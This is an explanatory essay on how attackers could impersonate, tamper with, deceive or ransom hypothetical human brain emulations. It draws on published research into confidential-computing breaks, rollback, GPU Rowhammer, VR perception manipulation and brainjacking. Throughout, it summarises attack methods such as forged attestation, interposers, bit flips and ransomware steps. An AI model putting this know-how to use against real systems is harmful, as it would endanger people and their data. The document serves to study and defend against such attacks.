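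Suppose an emulated finance director called Mara has a host that saves a snapshot of her every Sunday night. A thief copies the latest snapshot from the archive and starts it on Wednesday. The thief tells the copy that maintenance has kept her offline since Sunday and that the company needs to make an urgent payment. The copy believes this and calls the bank.

1. The bank asks for her password and the answers to her security questions. The copy gets them all right.
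2. Voice-recognition software compares the caller with earlier recordings. The thief has given the copy Mara's usual simulated voice, so they match.
3. A banker who knows Mara asks about their last conversation. They last spoke on Friday, and the copy remembers it. If they had spoken on Tuesday, the copy would have failed.
4. The bank sends a random number for Mara's chip to sign. The chip is at her usual host, so the thief can't produce a signature, and the bank refuses the payment.
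5. The thief calls back, says that the chip has broken, and asks to register a new one. If the bank falls back on security questions, the copy passes and receives a valid key of its own. If the bank contacts Mara through her usual host instead, she says that she never asked for a payment, and the fraud fails.

The chip is only as secure as the procedure for replacing it. If someone destroyed both Mara and the chip, a lawful backup of her would have the same trouble proving who it was as the thief's copy did. The chip also wouldn't stop whoever operates Mara's host, who could start a copy there and let it use the real chip.

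Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history. A register could list every lawful copy with its own public key, so an illicit copy would stand out as unlisted. The register would show which copy may use Mara's bank account, but not whether the other one is also Mara. A bank that uncovered the fraud might be speaking to a kidnapped person who remembered opening the account, and hanging up could cut off their only contact with the outside world.

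### Could anyone prevent it?

In 2011, members of an online forum debated how to stop people from torturing copies of people. The member who started the discussion observed that many players enjoy tormenting characters in computer games, and found it hard to imagine a world where copying people was easy but security was good enough to prevent abuse of the copies. Another member grouped the possible answers into technical security, policing and changes to human nature.

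The technical proposal was to make emulations physically impossible to copy and give each one control over its own experience, so that an attacker could only delete it. The member who suggested this conceded that the designers would apparently have to hide how the defences worked. Anyone who learned the design might be able to defeat the defences of every emulation that used it. Emulations that couldn't be copied would also have no backups. And people who wanted a victim might still find an unprotected mind, or build one from a recipe.

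Others hoped that people would become kinder. One member predicted that people would alter their own minds to be more empathetic, because empathy helps them cooperate. The objection was that sadists wouldn't volunteer, and that ordinary people might fear becoming easy prey if they gave up their capacity for violence. Another member suggested teaching the public that emulations, unlike game characters, can suffer. A critic pointed out that many people abuse animals, children and spouses who they know can suffer. Some of those who now hold back do so only because they fear the consequences, and they would have little to fear with a copy on a home computer.

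The remaining option was policing, which one member expected to work about as well as policing of other online crime, with regular arrests and a permanent underworld. Another proposed an association whose members would deal only with each other, accept surprise inspections of their computers, and use force to keep emulation technology from everyone else. Critics replied that this would need broad public agreement, and asked how an inspector would tell torture from a difficult game that someone had chosen to play. One compared the plan to random searches of every home for child abuse. Societies don't allow such searches even though child abuse is common, and the police usually need a reason to enter a home.

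As long as an emulation needs 40,000 chips, inspectors could watch a limited number of data centres without searching homes, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on reactors and fuel plants. If a desktop computer could run an emulation, inspectors would have to search homes or miss most of the crimes.

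## How could an attacker tamper with the computers that run an emulation?

Anyone who controls the computer running an emulation could read, pause, slow, copy, corrupt or delete it. Several companies and many employees usually share that control.

### The layers of a host

Each layer of a server relies on the layers beneath it. The table lists them from bottom to top. No computer runs a human emulation yet, so the entries are based on how ordinary servers work.

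| Layer | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Houses, powers and cools the machines | Stop or slow the emulation, or get at the hardware |
| Hardware | Calculates and stores the emulation's state | Read, corrupt or destroy that state |
| Firmware | Starts the chips and sets up their protections | Switch protections off before other software runs |
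| Virtual-machine manager | Divides one machine among several customers | Pause, slow, copy or delete whatever a customer is running |
| Operating system | Shares memory and processors among programs | Read, change or stop any program |
| Emulation software | Applies the rules by which neurons behave | Change those rules, or what the emulation senses |
| Saved state | Holds the snapshots | Copy, corrupt or delete snapshots, or replace a new one with an old one |

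An attacker who only wanted to stop the emulation could cut the power or pause the program. A paused emulation would experience no gap, and would learn of the pause only by comparing its clock with an outside one. If the host computer ran the emulation at a tenth of normal speed, a friend on the phone would seem to the emulation to talk ten times too fast.

An attacker who controls a low layer of a computer, such as its firmware, can usually control the layers above it, because software depends on whatever it runs on. The custodian might not notice the tampering. Constantin (2026), in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*, reported that a firmware update had silently switched off memory encryption on AMD's consumer processors. AMD made that change itself and didn't explain it, but an attacker who could alter a host's firmware might remove a protection just as quietly.

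### Supply-chain compromise

An attacker can also tamper with a layer before the custodian receives it. In 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A volunteer had hidden it there after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust.

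A similar backdoor in emulation software could reach every host that installed the update. Developers sign their updates so that nobody can alter them on the way to the customer, but a signature gives no protection if the attacker is one of the developers.

Hardware is harder than software to tamper with on a large scale, but it is also harder to inspect. A human emulation might need 40,000 graphics chips, which would fill 5,000 servers at eight chips per server. Few custodians would open every server to look for an extra circuit board.

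### Can a processor keep its owner out?

Most emulations would probably run on someone else's machines. Confidential computing is meant to protect programs from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees only scrambled data. Engineers call the protected area an enclave, or a confidential virtual machine if it holds a whole virtual machine. The owner can still shut down a program running inside one.

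Suppose an emulation's family wants to send its encrypted snapshot to such a host. Before releasing the key, they would want evidence that the host really is protecting the software. The processor can supply this through attestation:

1. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The family sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
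4. The family checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software they trust. If both are right, they send the key to the snapshot.

In 2025 researchers defeated these protections with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a processor and a memory module. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had built one for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, makes several memory addresses refer to the same physical location in memory, which lets an attacker reach data that the processor should protect.

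In WireTap and TEE.fail, two other attacks from that year, the attacker only reads the encrypted data and doesn't change it. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attacker can gradually work out which encrypted values stand for which real ones. WireTap worked on servers with older memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked current servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign a false report for any computer. They also passed attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips while running the work with no protection.

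A dishonest custodian with 5,000 servers would therefore need to open only one of them. An interposer couldn't reach most of the emulation directly, because the graphics chips in large data centres usually share a package with their memory. But *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's protection can't operate without Intel's or AMD's. If the custodian could forge the Intel or AMD processor's report, the family might send the key to an unprotected host.

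More attacks followed in 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 worth of parts that drops some of the processor's writes to memory. Other attacks need no physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious virtual-machine manager can misdirect the messages an AMD processor uses to set up its own protections. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a related attack on the same system. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation from a family of AMD server chips.

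| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Brief physical access | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with older memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access | A dictionary of encrypted values on Intel servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access | Attestation keys from current Intel servers, and other secret keys from AMD ones |
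| Fabricked, 2026 | Control of the host's software | Reading of protected memory and forged attestation on AMD |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the host's software | Reading and changing of protected memory, and forged attestation, on AMD |
| DDRop, 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Old data accepted as current on Intel and AMD, and forged attestation on Intel |

In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it doesn't promise to stop them. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position, and that Intel can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against.

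Schneier's reply seems right for emulations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. The guards help against burglars, but they work for the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access as possible routes of attack, and physical security would stop none of these if the operator cooperated.

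Some users have responded by accepting only processors they know are in a trusted place. Ordinary attestation doesn't establish this, because it verifies the software and not the processor's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the connection that carries it, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. A family could therefore check an honest host and then send the key to a compromised one.

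Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the processor, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. But it typically makes calculations at least thousands of times slower, and an emulation running at normal speed would need a data centre even without encryption. The operator could still pause or delete the encrypted emulation, or return it to an earlier state.

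### Rolling an emulation back

In a rollback attack, the attacker restores an emulation to an earlier snapshot. For example, an emulated accountant might discover on Thursday that her employer, who runs her host, has been falsifying invoices. The employer could restore Wednesday's snapshot and tell her that the server crashed. She would lose a day of memories, including the discovery, and would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

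Tampering would be hard to distinguish from routine maintenance. If, for illustration, each of 40,000 chips failed once every five years on average, one would fail almost every hour. The chips have to work in step, so each failure could stop the whole emulation until the operator replaced the chip and restored a recent snapshot. The emulated person would be used to losing a few minutes of memory this way, so they might not question the loss of a day.

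Wednesday's snapshot is genuine and has a valid signature, so checking the signature wouldn't expose the fraud. The host also needs a counter that can only go up. The host stores the counter's value in each snapshot and refuses to start any whose value is out of date.

*Hello Again* (2026) examined hardware counters of this kind in Intel and AMD computers. One manufacturer's chip leaked the secret key that protects its counter, and AMD used the counters in a way that left computers open to attack even if the chip itself was secure. These weaknesses let the researchers guess the PINs that unlock Windows computers. A computer normally blocks further attempts after too many wrong guesses, but restoring an earlier state erases the record of those guesses. An interrogator who kept restoring an emulated lawyer to an earlier state would likewise erase the lawyer's memory of previous questioning.

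DDRop points to a more selective kind of rollback. The processor can check that memory is encrypted, but not that it holds the latest data. If the interposer discards a write, the old data stays in place and decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current. If that memory held an emulation's connection strengths, an attacker could stop some of them from changing. The emulation might keep talking and working but fail to retain certain new memories. De Meulemeester and colleagues tested virtual machines, not brain models. An attacker would also have to know which parts of memory to freeze.

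### Leakage through timing and power

An observer can learn something about a program without decrypting its data. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the enclaves they attacked encrypted memory contents but not the addresses the processor accessed. Someone with physical access could record those addresses and reconstruct detailed patterns in the program's behaviour.

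An emulation that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived would be especially exposed to an attacker who could see which memory addresses it used, because those addresses would show which neurons had just fired. Someone who recorded all the addresses would have a more complete record of brain activity than neuroscientists can get from any living person, but would still have to work out what the activity meant.

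Timing and power use are cruder clues. The program would take longer over each step or draw more electricity when more neurons fired, because it would have more to compute. A power meter might show when the emulation was asleep, and perhaps when it was having something like a seizure, but it would be unlikely to reveal a password. No one has tried this on a human emulation.

The emulation software could hide these patterns by doing the same amount of work at every step. But it would then have to update every synapse each time, even the inactive ones, which would take thousands of times more updates.

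### Corrupting memory

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This is called Rowhammer, and it lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They searched part of its memory and found eight bits they could flip. They then used four of these, one at a time, against five image-recognition models running on the same card. They made 50 attempts on each model, moving it in memory between attempts so that the flip hit a different weight, and recorded the worst result.

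The damage depended almost entirely on which bit of the weight flipped. The computer stored each weight in 16 bits, as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Five bits give the power, and the highest of those five is worth 16. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips hit this bit, and the models' average accuracy fell from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction, where they could change a weight by at most about 6%, and no model's accuracy fell by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

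Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair any single flipped bit within a small block of data. It slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and some cloud companies left it off.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and change everything in the graphics card's memory. The researchers stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, then took over the whole computer. An attacker can therefore start with a program near the top of the stack of layers and work down.

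Later in 2026 the Toronto group also defeated error correction. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some land in the same block of memory. The card can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and three can escape detection. The researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards.

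The GPUThor attack caused about one crash an hour on an A6000 graphics card with error correction switched on. After four days of preparation, it could also take control of the host in under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August and that the attack code would become public on 15 November. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing for researchers, Nvidia still recommends error correction but now also advises operators to restrict what graphics cards can reach in the host's memory, watch for unusual errors and review who shares a card.

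The Toronto group found no bit flips on the cards it tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type large data centres favour. A human emulation would probably run on similar hardware, so these experiments don't show that anyone could corrupt one this way. But error correction also seemed sufficient when Nvidia recommended it, and GPUThor showed otherwise about a year later.

### Would a brain model fail as a neural network does?

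People lose neurons throughout their lives, and some have small strokes without noticing, so a few random bit flips in the data for an emulation's 100 trillion connections would probably do little harm. But an attacker could target a small region whose loss would do serious harm. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing a small region from each side of his brain, and afterward Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events.

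A flipped bit in a computer's memory could also make an emulated synapse 65,536 times stronger, which can't suddenly happen in a brain. Designers could limit this by storing each synapse's strength in a single byte, where the worst flip would move it by only half of the full range. The damage would also be limited because a neuron either fires or doesn't. One extremely strong synapse might make its target neuron fire far too often, but the target wouldn't pass a huge number on to the rest of the network, as happens in an image-recognition model.

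The greater danger would come from changes to values that many neurons share. If every neuron of one type used the same firing threshold, changing that number could silence millions of cells or make them all fire at once. In the GPUBreach experiments, changing one instruction in a shared mathematics library reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. An emulation might withstand a thousand random bit flips in its synapse data but fail after one in its code. Rewriting a particular memory or loyalty would be much harder than causing damage, because the attacker would have to know which connections to change and how.

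### Detecting and repairing damage

The emulation's code and shared settings rarely change, so the host can compare them with a stored fingerprint every few seconds. The state changes constantly, so the software could instead compute a checksum each time it wrote a block of memory and test it when it next read the block. This would catch a bit that flipped in between, but not an attacker who controlled the software and could calculate a new checksum, or who restored an old block together with its old checksum.

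An administrator could also watch the card's error counts for a sudden rise. But on the cards in the GPUThor experiments, the count of repaired errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and a triple flip may not be included in it.

The custodian could catch more tampering through redundant execution, which means running the same emulation on three separate hosts with the same inputs and accepting any result that two of them agree on. At the current estimate of up to $80,000 an hour for one emulation, three would cost up to $240,000 an hour. The hosts would have to do their arithmetic in exactly the same order, or tiny rounding differences would make their results diverge even without an attack. If emulations are conscious, the custodian would also be creating two extra people.

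A method that needs less computing is to save a snapshot at the start of each hour, record the inputs, and later rerun a random 1% of the hours on another host. If an attacker tampers with *k* separate hours, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*. The chance is 63% if the attacker tampers with 100 hours, but only 1% if all the tampering happens in a single hour. Neither method would reveal false sights and sounds if every host received the same ones.

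Detecting a rollback requires a witness outside the host. The host could send a friend or a rival custodian the fingerprint and number of each new snapshot, but not the snapshot itself. If the employer restored the accountant's Wednesday snapshot, the next snapshot would have a number that the witness had already received. The witness would need a way to reach the accountant without going through the employer, or she might never learn of the rollback.

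Repairing a corrupted emulation would mean restoring its last good snapshot. If an inspector discovered the tampering three weeks after it began, restoring the snapshot would remove the damage along with everything the emulation had learned and experienced since. Engineers might be able to save some of those memories by repairing only the damaged parts, but they would first have to distinguish the attacker's changes from three weeks of ordinary learning.

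## How could an attacker falsify what an emulation sees and hears?

An attacker could deceive an emulation by changing what it sees and hears, without altering its code or memories. People with bodies also fall for forged letters and fake voices, but they can put down the phone and look out of the window. An emulation would receive both the phone call and the view from the window through the same computer. The closest evidence comes from experiments on people wearing headsets and from research on brain implants.

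### From camera to simulated nerve

Suppose an emulation controls a robot in a warehouse. What it sees would pass through several stages:

1. The robot's camera turns light into a stream of pictures. If the emulation lives in a virtual world instead, a program draws the pictures.
2. A network carries the pictures to the host.
3. Translation software works out how a pair of eyes would respond to each picture, and produces matching signals for the million or so fibres in each simulated optic nerve.
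4. The emulation software delivers these signals to the simulated brain.
5. The brain's commands to its muscles travel back the other way and move the robot, which changes what the camera sees next.

Sounds, touch and messages from other people would arrive by similar routes. At any stage, an attacker could alter the data, delay it, replay an old recording or replace it. Small alterations can be enough to mislead. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) changed single characters, such as a 1 into a 7, to create test scenes for software that spots manipulated views. An attacker could also delay a fire alarm until it was too late, or show an emulated guard last night's recording of an empty corridor.

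Encryption would stop an outsider from changing the camera pictures on the network. But the software that translates the pictures into nerve signals has to decrypt them first, so whoever controls that software could remove a particular face from every camera's pictures at once. An attacker could also change the nerve signals directly, which would get past any check on the pictures. Editing the pictures would be easier, though, because it wouldn't require knowing how the brain represents a face.

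A host could also falsify the time an emulation sees. If it ran the emulation at half speed, it could slow every clock in the virtual room to match, and nothing in the room would look wrong. A live conversation would be harder to fake. The host could stretch a friend's voice so that it sounded normal to the emulation, but the emulation would take twice as long to reply, and the friend would hear the pauses. Nobody would notice such a delay in an exchange of letters.

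### Experiments with headsets

Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy (2019), in *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*, steered people across a room by moving the virtual world around them. They told 64 volunteers they would be playing games, and switched off the warning that normally appears when a player gets close to a wall. During the game, the software slid the virtual world at one centimetre a second towards a spot 1.9 metres away. Players who wanted to stay in the middle of the game had to keep stepping forward. Fifty-six of the 64 reached the spot without realising what was happening, and 13 learned how far they had gone only when they hit the wall.

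The attack worked on 51 of 54 players in four games that gave them a reason to stay near the centre, but on only 5 of 10 in a game that didn't. Previous experience of virtual reality made no measurable difference to how quickly people reached the spot. Casey and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the computer, so their results don't measure how hard it is to break in.

*The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) describes such attacks as exploiting human weaknesses rather than technical ones. A faithful emulation would inherit those weaknesses, including the tendency to miss changes it isn't paying attention to. *SwitchAR* (2025) relied on that tendency when it replaced a headset's live camera view with a 3D reconstruction of the same room. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and they still couldn't detect it in another run after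 the researchers told them about a manipulation.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the closest parallel to a captive emulation in *Inception Attacks*. They built an app that imitates a VR headset's entire system, including its home screen and web browser. When users leave a game expecting to return to the real home screen, the attack takes them to the imitation. Everything they open from there either runs inside the fake system or returns them to it afterwards.

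The researchers tried this on 27 people who believed they were rating apps. Only one, who used virtual reality daily, voiced suspicion, and that person still continued the session. All 27 typed their institutional ID into the fake browser. After the researchers explained the attack, 14 people remembered small differences, such as a cursor of the wrong size, but nearly all had taken these for ordinary glitches. Some experienced users said they were so used to glitches and updates that they wouldn't have thought anything was fake. An emulation that lived with frequent maintenance might react the same way.

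In a second experiment, 12 people talked in a virtual cabin to a researcher whose voice passed through the attacker's equipment. The attacker relayed the researcher's live voice for two questions and played recordings for two others. Ten people suspected nothing. The two who became suspicious were among four participants who spoke to the researcher every day. One had asked the researcher to clarify a question and got no answer, and the other thought a reply sounded too generic. Software that can imitate a voice in live conversation would probably have fooled more people than the recordings did.

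An attacker can sometimes influence people with virtual objects even when they know the objects aren't real. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people Apple headsets that add virtual objects to a view of the real room. In one task, virtual flowers made a rubbish bin look like a flowerpot, and 22 people gave up looking for the bin. Eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual, but assumed the whole pot was too and never considered that something real might be underneath. In another task, 23 people walked around virtual obstacles, but only three believed they were real. Some of the others worried that a virtual object might be hiding a real one.

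When participants in the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues noticed something odd, none of them first suspected an attack. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, an earlier experiment by Cheng, Tian and colleagues in which 21 participants took part and blamed malfunctions. The 2026 study had no comparison group without attacks, so its exact attack success rates, between 85% and 100%, deserve some caution. But the attack probably explains why 22 of 26 people failed to find a bin in plain sight.

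An attacker might not need to break into any software. In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ultrasound to disturb the motion sensors in headsets, which can mislead wearers about where they are walking. They also used electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor that helps set the distance between the lenses, which can make wearers dizzy. They tested five commercial devices and ran a study with 20 people. A similar attack on the warehouse robot could give its emulation false data even if the host was secure.

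These volunteers had little reason to expect an attack, and their sessions were short. An emulation might spend years in one virtual world and learn its quirks better than they could. But the volunteers had bodies that the attacker didn't control. In the Apple study, touch exposed fake objects more reliably than sight did, and in the games the wall was real. An emulation would feel a wall only if its software sent the right signals.

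### Signals sent straight into the brain

Headsets work through the eyes and ears, while some medical devices send signals directly into the nervous system. In 2009 Tamara Denning and colleagues used the word "neurosecurity" for protecting such devices from malicious people, and applied the usual security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability to them. They wanted to protect the patient's brain and free will as well as the data. An attacker might take control of a robotic limb, reprogram a brain stimulator or eavesdrop on its signals.

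In 2016, Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford used the term "brainjacking" for taking control of someone's brain implant without permission. The most common such implant, a deep brain stimulator, sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, often to treat Parkinson's disease. Doctors adjust it by radio. Pycroft, in *The latest cyber security threat?*, suggests that an attacker could use the same radio link to worsen a patient's pain or stop a patient from moving. A skilled attacker might also reinforce certain behaviour by stimulating areas involved in reward.

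*Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* distinguishes blind attacks, such as switching the stimulator off, which require no knowledge of the patient, from targeted attacks, which require knowing where the electrodes are and what condition the patient has. An attacker who controlled an emulation's host would find targeting easier, because the host could record how the whole brain responded to each change. This is an inference, because no one has had an emulation to test it on.

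Devices that replace a sense are more like an emulation's translation software. Developers interviewed in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* worried that a visual implant could mislead its user on a busy road, or that a hearing implant could filter out the sound of an approaching car. They were describing malfunctions, but an attacker might cause the same errors deliberately. *Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces* warns that attackers could install a manipulated update or send false feedback to the device.

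Makers of implants can't copy the protections of an ordinary computer, because small batteries limit what the devices can do and doctors need quick access in an emergency. Pycroft therefore considers some kind of back door almost a necessity. A custodian might want similar emergency access to an emulation's senses, for example to calm it during a seizure, and an attacker could use it too.

*Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation*, a 2025 review, warns that attackers could drain a brain implant's battery or feed its AI misleading data so that it fails to raise the alarm about a seizure. *Mind the gap*, also from 2025, points out that most ethics boards have no cybersecurity expert and may not realise that hacking is a risk in brain implant trials.

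These warnings do not describe injuries to actual patients. Researchers have broken into pacemakers and insulin pumps in demonstrations, but in 2016 Pycroft knew of no real attack on a brain implant. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* later called such an attack "currently hypothetical". The headset experiments are stronger evidence about deception because they measured how real people behaved, though only in a laboratory.

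### When the attacker controls the signature check

An emulation that suspected a trick might ask for proof. Suppose an emulation called Ines has a brother, Tomas, who learns that criminals have bribed someone at the company running her host. He writes to tell her to refuse that night's update, and he signs the message with a private key that only he has, to prove it is his.

1. The attacker, who already controls the host, changes "Refuse" to "Accept". The signature no longer matches the text.
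2. The host's checking software does the arithmetic and finds the mismatch.
3. The attacker has altered that software to show a green tick whatever the answer. Ines sees the tick and accepts the update.

The proof fails because Ines sees only a picture of the result, which the attacker can falsify without breaking the signature method or stealing Tomas's key. The attacker could just as easily make a genuine warning look forged.

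Yang and colleagues demonstrated a very similar attack with a bank. The connection between the headset and the bank was properly encrypted, but the browser on the headset was the attacker's fake, so it could read and change everything. When the user asked to transfer $1, the browser requested a $5 transfer from the bank and showed the user a confirmation page for $1.

Ines would need months of mental arithmetic to check the signature herself. With a typical 2,048-bit RSA key, she would have to multiply two 617-digit numbers 17 times, dividing each result by another 617-digit number. By the methods taught in school, this takes about 13 million single-digit multiplications, or five months at one a second without sleep. She would also have to remember her brother's public key and calculate the message's fingerprint. She would have to do all of this in her head because the attacker could change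 any digits she wrote down.

Attestation might help Tomas find out what software the host was running, if nobody had forged the report. But he would still have to tell Ines through the host.

A much simpler method would suit human memory better. Before her brain was scanned, Ines and Tomas could have met in person and memorised a different secret word for each message he might need to send, such as "walnut" for "refuse" and "harbour" for "accept". An attacker who intercepted "walnut" couldn't change the message to "accept" without knowing the word "harbour". If Ines and Tomas had picked the words at random from a list of 2,000, a guess would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. Each word would work only once, and the attacker could still block the message.

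Snapshots would weaken even this method, because an attacker could restore Ines after each wrong guess and try another word. At five minutes an attempt, finding the right word would take about three and a half days on average. Using two words for each message would raise the average to 19 years, unless the attacker ran many copies at once. The attacker might get the words sooner by impersonating Tomas and telling one copy that he had forgotten them.

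### Help from outside

Tomas could send the same warning through several phone companies, so that an attacker would have to intercept all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each company's line and a 5% chance of controlling the host, and that these chances are independent. With one line, the attacker has a 14.5% chance of being able to change the warning. With three lines, the chance falls to 5.1%, but adding more lines can't bring it below 5%, because they all end at the host.

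The table compares how well the checks work against attackers with different amounts of control. It is based on reasoning, since nobody has tested these checks on an emulation.

| Check | Attacker controls one network line | Attacker controls the emulation's senses | Attacker can also copy and restore the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checked by the host's software | Works | Fails | Fails |
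| Same message over several lines | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Memorised secret words | Works | Exposes altered messages but not blocked ones | Fails once the attacker finds the words |
| Questions from a close friend | Probably works | Might alert the friend, but not the emulation | Fails if a copy answers |

If Ines tried to escape the deception by moving to another host and comparing her memories with the news there, the attacker could fake the move. Similarly, when people in the headset experiment closed a game, they thought they had left it, but they had entered the attacker's imitation of the place they expected.

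A friend outside can act even if Ines doesn't know that anything is wrong. Tomas could visit the warehouse and see whether her descriptions matched it. He could also ask unexpected questions, since an unanswered request for clarification gave the attacker away in the virtual cabin. If her answers worried him, he could call the police or ask another company to inspect the host. This wouldn't help an emulation with no friends outside its host.

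### Suspecting a simulation

Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality at the time. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, and he thinks this suspicion would make it especially loyal and reliable. If a stranger offered an emulated treasurer a bribe, for example, she might refuse in case her employer was watching.

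The mere possibility of being deceived is usually a poor reason for doubt. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* argues that if brains in vats are rare enough, and you have no specific evidence that you are one, you have no reason to seriously suspect it. Frequent tests with fake emergencies would remove that reassurance, because deception would no longer be rare. If a custodian staged 99 fake emergencies for every real one, an emulation that couldn't tell them apart should give the next one a 1% chance of being real.

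Suppose that reacting to a fake emergency costs the emulation a day's pay. If it cares only about its pay, it should react only if ignoring a real emergency would cost more than 99 days' pay. It would still try to escape from a kidnapper, because the possible loss is so large. But it might reasonably ignore a warning that someone had altered a few of its files, even though that could be the first sign of something worse.

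The harm from suspicion also depends on which behavior the tests reward. An emulation that had learned to evacuate promptly in every drill would probably do so in a real emergency too. But an emulation whose employer mostly tested obedience might find real evidence that the employer was selling stolen copies, take it for a loyalty test, and keep quiet.

The headset users blamed glitches and updates for what they noticed, and an emulation accustomed to tests could also mistake an attack for a test. An attacker could exploit this by telling the emulation that a real break-in was a drill. A custodian might reserve one alarm for real emergencies and promise never to use it in tests, but an attacker who controlled the emulation's hearing could stop it from hearing that alarm.

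## How would ransomware against a running mind work?

An attacker who had taken over an emulation's host could stop the emulation and demand money to restart it, without having to deceive it. Criminals already extort hospitals and companies in a similar way with ransomware, malicious software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. Nobody has held an emulation to ransom, so the evidence comes from attacks on ordinary computers and from kidnappings.

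### From break-in to demand

The people who write ransomware often rent it to others, who carry out the attacks. According to an early version of *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, an attack on a hospital typically begins when an employee clicks a link in an email that seems to come from someone trustworthy, or when the attacker exploits a known flaw in widely used software. The attacker then collects administrators' passwords and uses them to reach more machines. Before doing anything that staff would notice, the attacker looks for backups and deletes or encrypts them, because a victim who can restore everything has little reason to pay.

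The encryption usually works much like a brain archive's, except that only the attacker has the private key needed to undo it. The attacker then leaves a note with a price and a deadline.

An emulation's size wouldn't protect it from ransomware. Its state might fill 3 petabytes, but spread across 5,000 servers that is only 600 gigabytes each, and a server that encrypted 2 gigabytes a second would finish in five minutes. If the custodian had already encrypted the snapshots, as a careful one would, the attacker might be able to lock them even faster by copying the custodian's 32-byte key and erasing the original.

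The table compares a hospital with an emulation's host. The last column rests on reasoning.

| Step | At a hospital | At an emulation's host |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A deceptive email or an unpatched flaw | The same, or a bribed technician |
| Spread | Stolen passwords open more servers | Stolen passwords open the machines that run the emulation and store its snapshots |
| Theft | The attacker copies patient records | The attacker copies a snapshot |
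| Destruction of backups | The attacker deletes the spare records | The attacker deletes the other snapshots |
| Encryption | Doctors can't open records or scans | The emulation stops and nobody can restart it |
| Demand | Money for the key and for keeping the records private | Money for the key and for not running, selling or publishing the copy |

Theft came later than the other steps. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) recounts that most attackers still relied mainly on encryption in 2020 and 2021, but a growing number also stole data and threatened to release it. This is called double extortion, and it works even on a hospital with good backups. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group called BlackCat attacked an American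 hospital network and leaked photographs of breast cancer patients naked from the waist up.

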